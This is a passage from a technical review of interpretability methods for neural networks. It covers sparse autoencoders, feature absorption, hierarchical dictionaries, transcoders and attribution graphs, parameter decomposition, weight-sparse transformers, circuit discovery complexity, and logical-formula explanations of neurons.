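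On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' on/off patterns by 7.5%. Levinson also tested whether a language model could use a written description of each latent to tell real examples from altered ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. But the new autoencoder copied GPT-2's activations less accurately, with a squared error 9.3% higher than the ordinary autoencoder's. Replacing the activations with the new autoencoder's copies raised GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary autoencoder's copies.

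The average gain is statistically reliable, but only 51.6% of matched latents scored higher than before. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse than they were with no penalty. Results on the larger model Gemma 2 9B showed the same trend, but Levinson calls them only directional.

In the paper's examples, joint training also separated the senses of a word, which is a different kind of splitting from Einstein's. The ordinary autoencoder had one latent for "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", and joint training gave each sense its own latent. It also split "let" into three uses and, on Gemma, "cookies" into baked ones and browser ones. Separating senses is useful, but it doesn't break a concept into ingredients, because the old latents covered one sense or another, whereas "blue square" combines blue and square. It also didn't always make latents easier to describe. The old latent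 for "too" scored 0.727 on the description test, while the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries grow, broad latents often break up into narrow ones, which is called *feature splitting*. A latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The network may still use the general concept, but the dictionary no longer has an entry for it. Some splits do little harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l, which a reader can easily join with "or".

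*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It did not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell it. A latent specific to "short" activated instead. Its direction contained a weak "starts with S" component, but it activated about five times as strongly as the general latent normally does, which compensated for the weak component.

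Chanin and colleagues then checked whether the model uses that component. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's choice of first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off made almost no difference. So the "short" latent was providing some of the first-letter information that the general latent normally provides.

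The cause is the same as for blue squares, except that one feature now never appears without the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that represents the two features separately needs two active latents for the word. If the "short" latent also includes the direction for "starts with S", one is enough. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the other feature's direction.

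Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones. It makes definitions longer and less informative. The accurate definition of the general latent is something like "starts with S, except for 'short' and certain other words", and the exceptions come from the autoencoder's training rather than from anything the language model does.

The argument about active latents describes the best solution, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions and trained 200 autoencoders on it. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of the features had a matching latent. The predicted merging of features didn't happen either. The autoencoders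 spread each input over a share of their latents 10 to 28 times as large as the true description needed.

Plascencia used a plain, older autoencoder, a strict matching rule, and more simultaneous features than most toy experiments, so newer autoencoders may well do better. Still, accurate reconstruction does not prove that a dictionary has found the right parts.

### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

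Absorption also hides the relation between general and specific concepts. If "starts with S" switches off whenever "short" switches on, their activity won't show that "starts with S" includes "short". Several groups have therefore tried to train dictionaries that keep both the general and the specific concepts.

Description length gives another argument for this. Suppose half of all pictures contain an animal, and half of those animals are birds. With separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", the two signals take 1.62 bits per picture. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending "animal" first and "bird" only when "animal" is on, which takes 1.5 bits. The average number of active latents rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so minimizing a sparsity penalty would never lead to this arrangement.

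Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction term instead. They choose a series of dictionary sizes, each containing the one before, like Russian dolls. The main part of the loss is

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the copy that the first m latents produce on their own. A small set of early latents has to make a decent copy without any help from later ones, so it pays for them to be general.

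One example comes from a model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responds to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent does not respond to "Lily", which has its own latent. Matryoshka training discourages this gap because the smallest dictionary may not contain the "Lily" latent, and its reconstruction would then lose the information that Lily is female. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that repeating the training is not guaranteed to produce the same useful latents.

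Matryoshka training encourages levels but doesn't record which latent belongs under which, while other designs build in these links. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), every top-level latent has its own small dictionary, which contributes only while that latent is active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent at most one parent and sets a latent to zero whenever its parent is inactive.

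Cao and colleagues also show why activity alone is poor evidence for a link. Earlier work mostly looked for pairs in which the parent is active whenever the child is. By this test, a latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens has many children, regardless of its meaning. Another latent responded to time words such as "today" and "morning", but its apparent children included one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because the time latent was also faintly active on those words.

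Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of parent and child both to point towards the child's concept. They estimate the concept's direction by training a simple classifier on the activations. This condition isn't enough by itself either. For a "Monday" latent, it ranks a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" above the real parent.

### Comparing the hierarchies

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) allow a latent to have several parents. Their method, AG-SAE, evaluates each set of parents as a whole and keeps it only if it fits better than its own subsets and other candidates. They compared it with the alternatives on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a link as valid if it held up on new text, the child added something beyond its parents, and a language model judged that the meanings fit.

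| Method | Absorption (lower is better) | Links that pass all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, links added afterwards | 51.4 | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka SAE, as a tree | 12.7 | 22.4% |
| HSAE, which learns latents and links together | 10.2 | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1 | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2 | 69.6% |

All the hierarchical methods greatly reduce absorption. Tree SAE has the least, but Shen and colleagues say it had an advantage on this measure because it used fewer active latents than the others. But low absorption doesn't guarantee good links. The ordinary SAE has the most absorption, yet its links pass more often than those of the Matryoshka and Tree SAEs.

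The tests come from the team behind AG-SAE, the method that won, and two of them closely resemble AG-SAE's training criteria. But AG-SAE also led on the judgement of meaning, which played no part in its training. On that test, 77% of its single-parent links passed, compared with 69% for the ordinary SAE. Cao and colleagues, testing on GPT-2, found that Tree SAE identified far more coherent pairs than Matryoshka. The two teams used different models and different tests of link quality, so the ranking of methods is still open.

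### Does a parent define its child?

The definition "a square is a rectangle with four equal sides" combines a more general concept with the property that distinguishes squares from other rectangles. A link from parent to child supplies only "a square is a rectangle". In a Tree SAE, the child is active when its parent is active and its own encoder weights give a positive result. Those weights correspond to "with four equal sides", but nobody has defined them. A tree eight levels deep can therefore have correct links at every level without defining any of its concepts.

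A hierarchy of latents can also put concepts in the wrong order for a definition chain. The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 combines detectors for heads facing left and heads facing right. The hierarchy would make "dog head" the parent and the two special cases its children, but a definition chain that follows the network's computation starts with the special cases. The car's windows and wheels aren't more general kinds of car, so a tree of general and specific concepts has no natural place for them.

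Several parents together come closer to a definition than one does, because they can combine conditions, as in "blue and square". The best example from Shen and colleagues is a latent for "appellant", the party that appeals against a court's decision. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, to forms of the word "appeal", and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child was active (91%), and the child was active on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were (99%). For any single parent, the child was active on at most 38% of the tokens where that parent was. The three parents together therefore predict the child's activity very well, in terms a lawyer could understand.

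The directions match less well. The parents' contributions together account for only 55% of the child's contribution to the activation, though this is more than the 45% for the best pair and the 25% for the best single parent. Shen and colleagues also picked this example because its vocabulary is easy to read. Of the roughly 30,700 active latents in their dictionary, only 5.4% have more than one parent, and 65% have no links.

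AG-SAE would also reject some good definitions, because it requires every child to improve the copy beyond what its parents achieve. If the direction of "blue square" were exactly the sum of "blue" and "square", the child would add almost nothing, and the method would discard the link as redundant. That makes sense for organising a dictionary without duplicates, but it means AG-SAE selects concepts that refine their parents and filters out those that only combine them.

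Even for "appellant", the evidence shows only that the parent latents predict the child. Intervening on the latents of one layer can't show whether the parents produce the child, because an SAE computes all its latents from the same activation at the same time. Setting "appeal" to zero in the list of latents leaves "appellant" unchanged. In a Tree SAE, the child would switch off, but only because Cao and colleagues built that rule into the autoencoder. Finding out what the language model itself computes "appellant" from requires changing earlier layers and observing the effect, or training a *transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that predicts a network component's output from its input.

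## Defining a concept by the computation that produces it

Researchers have to follow information from one layer to the next to find out what a language model computes "appellant" from. In a typical model, each token has a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its result. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process one token at a time. MLP layers make concepts hard to define because an SAE latent before the layer affects one after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own cut-off. The earlier latent may therefore matter a lot on one input and not at all on another.

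### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by replacing the whole MLP layer with a *transcoder*. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's. The encoder, which ends in a ReLU step, turns the activation x into latent strengths z(x), and the decoder turns these into an output, TC(x). The difference is in the training. An SAE has to copy x, while a transcoder receives x and has to produce the MLP layer's output for it:

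L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁.

The last term is a sparsity penalty, as in an SAE. Each transcoder latent has an input direction, which determines when it activates, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. It therefore represents a step in the layer's calculation, whereas an SAE latent represents only part of an activation.

Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. The sample is small, but transcoder latents don't seem any harder to understand than SAE latents. They probably have the same faults, since the sparsity penalty still favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

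### The strength of a connection

Suppose latent i has the output direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer has the input direction eⱼ. Before the ReLU step, latent j's reading is eⱼ · x + bⱼ, where x is the residual stream and bⱼ is a constant. Since x is a sum and one of its terms is zᵢdᵢ, latent i contributes

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to that reading. The strength zᵢ depends on the input, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every input once training is over. It is the connection strength between the two latents.

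For a made-up example in three dimensions, let an "Austin" latent have the input direction (2, 1, −1) and the constant −4. Three earlier latents have these output directions:

| Earlier latent | Output direction | Connection to "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| capital city | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| California | (0, 0, 2) | 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 |

If "Texas" and "capital city" are both active at strength 3, the reading is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so "Austin" activates. With only one of them, the reading is −1 and "Austin" stays off. If "California" joins the other two at strength 1, the reading falls to zero and "Austin" turns off. This computation therefore defines "Austin" as "Texas and capital city, but not California".

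The same product can connect a latent directly to the model's vocabulary, because each token enters the residual stream as a known list of numbers. For one latent in the first MLP layer of GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the strongest connections were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. This definition has a depth of one, and its base terms are pieces of words. For a latent in a later layer, the researchers find the earlier latents that contribute most to it, then repeat the search for each of those, keeping only the strongest at every step.

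### Tracing one answer

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this method in *Circuit Tracing*, which describes how to build an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how latents contributed to one output on one prompt. They start with a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose latents each take their input at one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Replacing all the MLP layers with these latents gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

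Half is too low for explaining any particular answer, so they make corrections for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that keep the activations in range, and hold both fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP layer's, they add the difference back as an *error node*. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, but this proves very little, because even a transcoder with no latents would pass. The error nodes would contain the MLP layer's entire output.

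With attention fixed, the latents affect each other's readings only by addition. The edge from source s to target t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t),

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the connection strength, including routes through the fixed attention patterns. A latent's incoming edges add up to its reading. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path that reaches one ends there without an explanation.

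Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues turn each latent's incoming edges into shares that sum to one, ignoring signs. They multiply the shares along a path, so a step of 0.5 followed by a step of 0.4 counts as 0.2. If A now stands for the table of shares, the sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

They then drop the nodes with little total influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes, while the share of behaviour explained falls by about 20%. On one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that 87% of the important inputs came from latents rather than errors. The score was 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

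The last step, grouping latents into *supernodes*, is manual. On that kind of prompt, three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers group the three together. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked well enough.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could have worked out the state first. With "Dallas" and "capital" as base terms, the main route in the graph reads:

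1. *Texas* is active because of "Dallas".
2. *Say a capital* is active because of "capital".
3. *Say Austin* is active because of *Texas* and *say a capital* together.

The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The researchers tested this on the original model by setting groups of latents to negative values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. They also replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. For some places that are not US states, the researchers had to add the new latents at greater strength to make the swap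 work.

### From a trace to a definition

The Dallas graph shows why "Texas" was active on one prompt, but the reason would be different on a prompt about Houston, so the graph doesn't define "Texas". A definition has to cover every way "Texas" can become active, so connection strengths that don't depend on the input are useful. Ameisen and colleagues had the most success with the addition of two-digit numbers, where they could try every possible problem. A latent for "say a number ending in 5" has strong connections from latents for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar pairs of final digits. Joining these latents with "or" gives a short definition that people can check.

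Addition also shows that some concepts need an intermediate step. A latent's reading before the cut-off is a sum of one term for each number plus a constant. If f(a, b) is the reading for a + b, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same terms. A latent for "the sum is 5" must have positive readings for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The right-hand side is then positive too, so the latent also activates for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. No latent can compute the sum directly from the two numbers, so the definition must pass through something like the "6 + 9" latents.

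Outside arithmetic, the connection strengths are harder to use. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection, including pairs that never activate together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a latent for "say a game name", many had no clear link to games. They got a more sensible list by weighting each connection V by how often its two ends are active together:

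V′ᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is the average over a large amount of text. But a latent that always prevents another from activating gets a weight of zero by this formula, so the "but not California" part of a definition would disappear.

The latents may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. A definition of "say 'during'" would have to start by combining many special cases.

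The depth of a chain depends partly on the tool. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders with one dictionary per layer give a path of seven steps, all versions of "Copenhagen". A cross-layer transcoder merges these steps into latents in the first layer. The merged path is easier to read but hides some of what happens in between, where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents appear to strengthen each other. A post listed on GreaterWrong in February 2026 criticizes cross-layer transcoders in its title, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

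### How often the graphs help, and later extensions

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are the successes. This is a respectable result for a method that had only recently moved from small open models to a commercial one. Still, most attempts to define an arbitrary concept this way will probably fail.

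Fixed attention patterns are one reason for the failures. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows that the name came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model drew on that token. Error nodes can also hide most of a computation, as they did for a malware request written in scrambled capitals. And the graphs include only active latents, so they miss cases that depend on a latent being suppressed.

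Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, dealt with attention four months later. An attention head scores each pair of tokens by multiplying their residual streams through a fixed matrix, W_QK. If SAE latents with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ make up one token's activation, and latents with strengths aⱼ and directions vⱼ make up the other's, the score expands into

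Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ),

plus constants and error terms. Each term belongs to one pair of latents. For "Aunt Sally", important pairs involved a latent for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed that latent's effect on the scores of the relevant heads, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts.

A concept's real definition can be far from the obvious one. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads respond if the stated colour fits "banana" and others respond if it doesn't. The model doesn't seem to work out the colour of bananas first and then compare. The same heads check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so the concept "correct answer" depends partly on something like "these two things go together".

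Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs at every layer to explain attention on single prompts. With these SAEs, the connections through MLP layers again change with the input, which makes them less suited to a general definition.

Most later work has extended attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a latent's connections to later layers predict whether changing the latent will change the model's behaviour. That would help researchers choose which latents are worth defining.

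### Splitting the weights

Transcoders imitate a layer, and the imitation may work differently from the original. *Parameter decomposition* avoids this by splitting the network's own weights into parts, each of which should be one mechanism. The first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components, θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, each as long as θ itself. Training then pursues three aims:

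- the components add up to the original weights (faithfulness);
- on each input, the few components that matter most give the same output as the whole network (minimality);
- each component is simple, in the sense that its weight matrices involve few independent directions (simplicity).

The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, has an ideal solution of this kind. Its weight matrix W has one column per feature. Each component contains one of these columns and zeros elsewhere, so the five components add up to W. If only feature 3 is on, deleting the other four components doesn't change the output. The readings for the other features, after adding the constant of −0.31, are zero or negative both before and after the deletion.

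APD recovered components of this kind in a toy model of superposition. It also separated the parts of two other networks, one that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons and one that spreads each function over two layers. The researchers knew the right answer in advance in all three cases. They list the amount of compute APD needs and its sensitivity to settings among the things to improve.

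*Stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), also from 2025, makes the idea more practical. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that SPD uses smaller pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction, much like a transcoder latent. A small extra network estimates how important each piece is for the current input. Training shrinks the unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

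Random tests can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each change an output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by about 0.03, but deleting only the 5,000 upward pieces changes it by 5. The pieces therefore matter as a group, and a definition that leaves them out relies on their effects happening to cancel.

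*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces a successor, VPD, which searches for the most damaging deletions during training and adds a penalty meant to favour simple computations. Researchers had mostly tried APD and SPD on toy models, but VPD decomposes a whole language model trained on natural text. Parameter decomposition now looks like a serious alternative to transcoders, though it has a much shorter record of explained behaviours. Components also come without names, so people have to work out what each one does.

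### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the tool used to interpret it (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them.

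The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still did it well, with every other part fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting only the circuit ruined performance on the task.

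The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it translates directly into definitions:

1. *Quote* is positive on both single and double opening quotes.
2. *Quote type* is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones.
3. *Closing mark* is the quote type at the token where *quote* is active.

The depth is two, and the base terms are tokens. The parts in this circuit have 41 connections to the network. Only nine are used here, so the other 32 may play a role elsewhere. The researchers found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across the rest of the training data.

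A second circuit shows why a definition is more useful than a label. The model's task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. To do this, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. The result rises with the depth of nesting and could reasonably be labelled "nesting depth", but it measures the share of tokens that are open brackets. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket when a nested list was long, and they were right. A stray open bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, making the model close a single list with two brackets. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

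The circuit for brackets has only 4 connections, but its parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

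They suggest using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one instead. They trained the two together, with *bridges* that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed "quote type" in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

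### Image networks

Researchers worked out how InceptionV1 detects cars by reading its weights by hand, and later work on image models automates parts of this. The *Visual Concept Connectome*, by Matthew Kowal, Richard Wildes and Konstantinos Derpanis, groups image regions that produce similar activations and treats each group as a concept. It then measures how sensitive each concept in a later layer is to each concept in an earlier one. This produces a map of the whole network with weighted links between concepts, which people can read from the output back towards simple textures and colours. The links measure influence but don't show whether the network combines two parts with "and" or with "or".

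*Chain-of-Explanation* adds a verbal description of each visual concept, using a model that handles both images and text. If a concept has several meanings, it picks the one that fits the current image. It then traces the concepts behind a decision and explains the decision in words. Such descriptions are based on the network's responses, so they can be wrong about what the network computes.

Transcoders have also been applied to models that work with images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both pictures and text, and relies on human experts to extract the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds such graphs for diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. Its graphs show that influence on the result shifts from the text to the emerging image as generation goes on. The graphs also helped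 choose which latents to edit when a model is biased towards one colour for an object. This worked better than choosing latents that are active at the same time, but on one model the edits still destroyed a third of the objects.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Most automatic searches remove a connection and check the result. The best-known procedure, ACDC, comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Arthur Conmy and colleagues. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on each connection with the signal from a different prompt. ACDC removes the connection if the output hardly changes and restores it otherwise. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the next number should be above 32, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The connected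 units are large, many of them whole attention heads, so the result shows where a computation happens but doesn't define it.

Testing connections one at a time is slow, so researchers use several shortcuts. Gradient methods use the slope of the output to estimate the effect of every removal at once, but the estimates are accurate only for small changes. Gao and colleagues give each node a switch and train all the switches together, with a penalty for every node that stays on. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the links from recorded activations, without any interventions. The computation it needs grows with the number of pairs of locations it considers, so it is worth using only when that number is moderate. A method that uses recordings alone may also link two parts only because both depend on a third.

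Using smaller units produces larger circuits. Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits of SAE latents with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. A definition that large may be faithful, but it is not locally simple.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A shorter circuit gives a shorter definition, so ideally we would find the smallest circuit that works. An example shows why no general method is likely to do this quickly. Suppose a network receives one word at a time from a list of 1,000. Each neuron in its middle layer responds to its own set of words, and the output is on if any neuron is on. In the full network, every word turns the output on. A circuit that keeps only some of the neurons gives the same output if every word still activates at least one of them.

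Finding the smallest circuit then means choosing the fewest selections that together include every word. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most experts believe none exists. Trying every circuit is impractical, since 50 neurons already allow about 10¹⁵ of them.

Removing neurons one at a time is quick, but it can leave a circuit far larger than necessary. Suppose one neuron responds to all 1,000 words and 1,000 others respond to one word each. If the search tests the general neuron first, it removes it, because the others still cover every word. It then can't remove any more, so the circuit has 1,000 neurons when one would have been enough. For this simple type of network, it is safer to build the circuit up by repeatedly adding the neuron that covers the most new words. For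 1,000 words, the resulting circuit is at most about 7.5 times as large as the smallest possible one. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee a much better ratio as the list of words grows. Real networks also have negative weights, so adding a part can break a circuit that worked, and this guarantee no longer applies.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied many versions of circuit discovery for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They found that many are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is good enough, though more modest goals can be feasible.

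These results concern the worst case. Training may produce networks whose circuits are easier to find, and Gao's sparse models are an attempt to ensure this. But even checking a circuit on every possible input can take too long, because 100 on/off inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. In practice, researchers test a circuit on a sample of prompts, and it may fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims for automatic searches whose results come with a proof.

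## Searching for logical formulas that match a unit

Tracing a computation is slow, and on most prompts it doesn't give a satisfying answer. A faster approach considers only which inputs a unit (a neuron, a latent or any other direction) responds to. It then searches for a formula in familiar terms, such as "(water or river) and not blue", that is true of the same inputs. Such a formula is a definition of depth one, because it uses only base terms.

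### Overlap between a neuron and a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020) introduced the method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They extended Network Dissection, a procedure by David Bau and colleagues that gives each neuron a single label.

The image-network neurons that Mu and Andreas studied each produce a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. They enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and turn it into a yes-or-no mask by marking the positions where the activation is among the neuron's top 0.5% across all pictures. The base terms are also masks, made from the data set's labels for objects, parts and colours. The mask for "water", for example, marks every position with that label. AND, OR and NOT combine these masks position by position.

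The score of a formula is its *intersection over union* (IoU). If N is the set of positions where the neuron fires and F is the set of positions where the formula is true,

IoU = |N ∩ F| / |N ∪ F|.

Identical masks score 1, and masks that never overlap score 0. In an invented example, a neuron fires at 100 positions:

| Formula | Positions covered | Overlap with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
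| water | 80 | 50 | 50/130 = 0.38 |
| water OR river | 120 | 80 | 80/140 = 0.57 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 90 | 75 | 75/115 = 0.65 |

Adding "river" to the formula gains 30 hits (positions where both the formula and the neuron are on) and only 10 extras (positions where the formula is on but the neuron is off). Excluding "blue" then loses 5 hits but removes 25 extras. These numbers are made up, but Mu and Andreas found a neuron with this formula in a scene-recognition network.

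### Keeping ten formulas at a time

Mu and Andreas had 1,105 labelled concepts and allowed formulas of up to ten concepts. If each new concept can be joined with AND, OR or AND NOT, there are about 5 × 10³⁴ ways to write a ten-concept formula, far too many to try, so they used *beam search*. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every concept in the vocabulary, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach the maximum length. Each round of extension tests only about 33,000 formulas.

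The search may miss two concepts that score badly alone but well together. Suppose a neuron fires at exactly the 100 positions that show a red vehicle. "Red" and "vehicle" each cover 2,000 positions, including these 100, so each scores 0.05. The vocabulary also has ten narrow labels, such as "fire engine", each of which covers a different ten of the 100 positions and nothing else. These labels each score 0.10, so they take all ten places.

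The search can still add "red" to a formula it has kept, but this doesn't help. "Fire engine OR red" scores 0.05 and "fire engine AND red" scores 0.10, while any two narrow labels joined with OR score 0.20. The search never tests "red AND vehicle", which would score 1. Its best formula scores 0.30 with three concepts and 1 with ten, but the ten-concept formula is a list of special cases instead of a two-word definition.

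### How well the formulas fit

Mu and Andreas explained the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a widely used image network. The average IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%, and longer formulas added little. Both scores are low. If a formula covers as many positions as the neuron's mask, an IoU of 0.1 means the two share only 18% of their positions. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the enlarged grid, which is too coarse to follow the outline of an object.

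Longer formulas can still correct a misleading label. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The neuron apparently detects sports fields in general.

Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the meaningful combinations, the words don't seem related at first. For example, one neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that it responds to vertical rails, for which the data set has no label.

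They ran the same search on a language network that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The base terms were mostly individual words and parts of speech. Many neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when the second sentence contains "nobody".

Mu and Andreas then compared each neuron's IoU with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate it. Neurons with better-fitting formulas were associated with higher accuracy in the image network (a correlation of 0.31) but lower accuracy in the language network (−0.60). Their explanation is that judging whether one sentence follows from another can't be done from a few words alone, so a neuron that a short formula describes well has probably learned a shortcut. A well-fitting formula therefore doesn't show that the neuron's concept is useful for the task.

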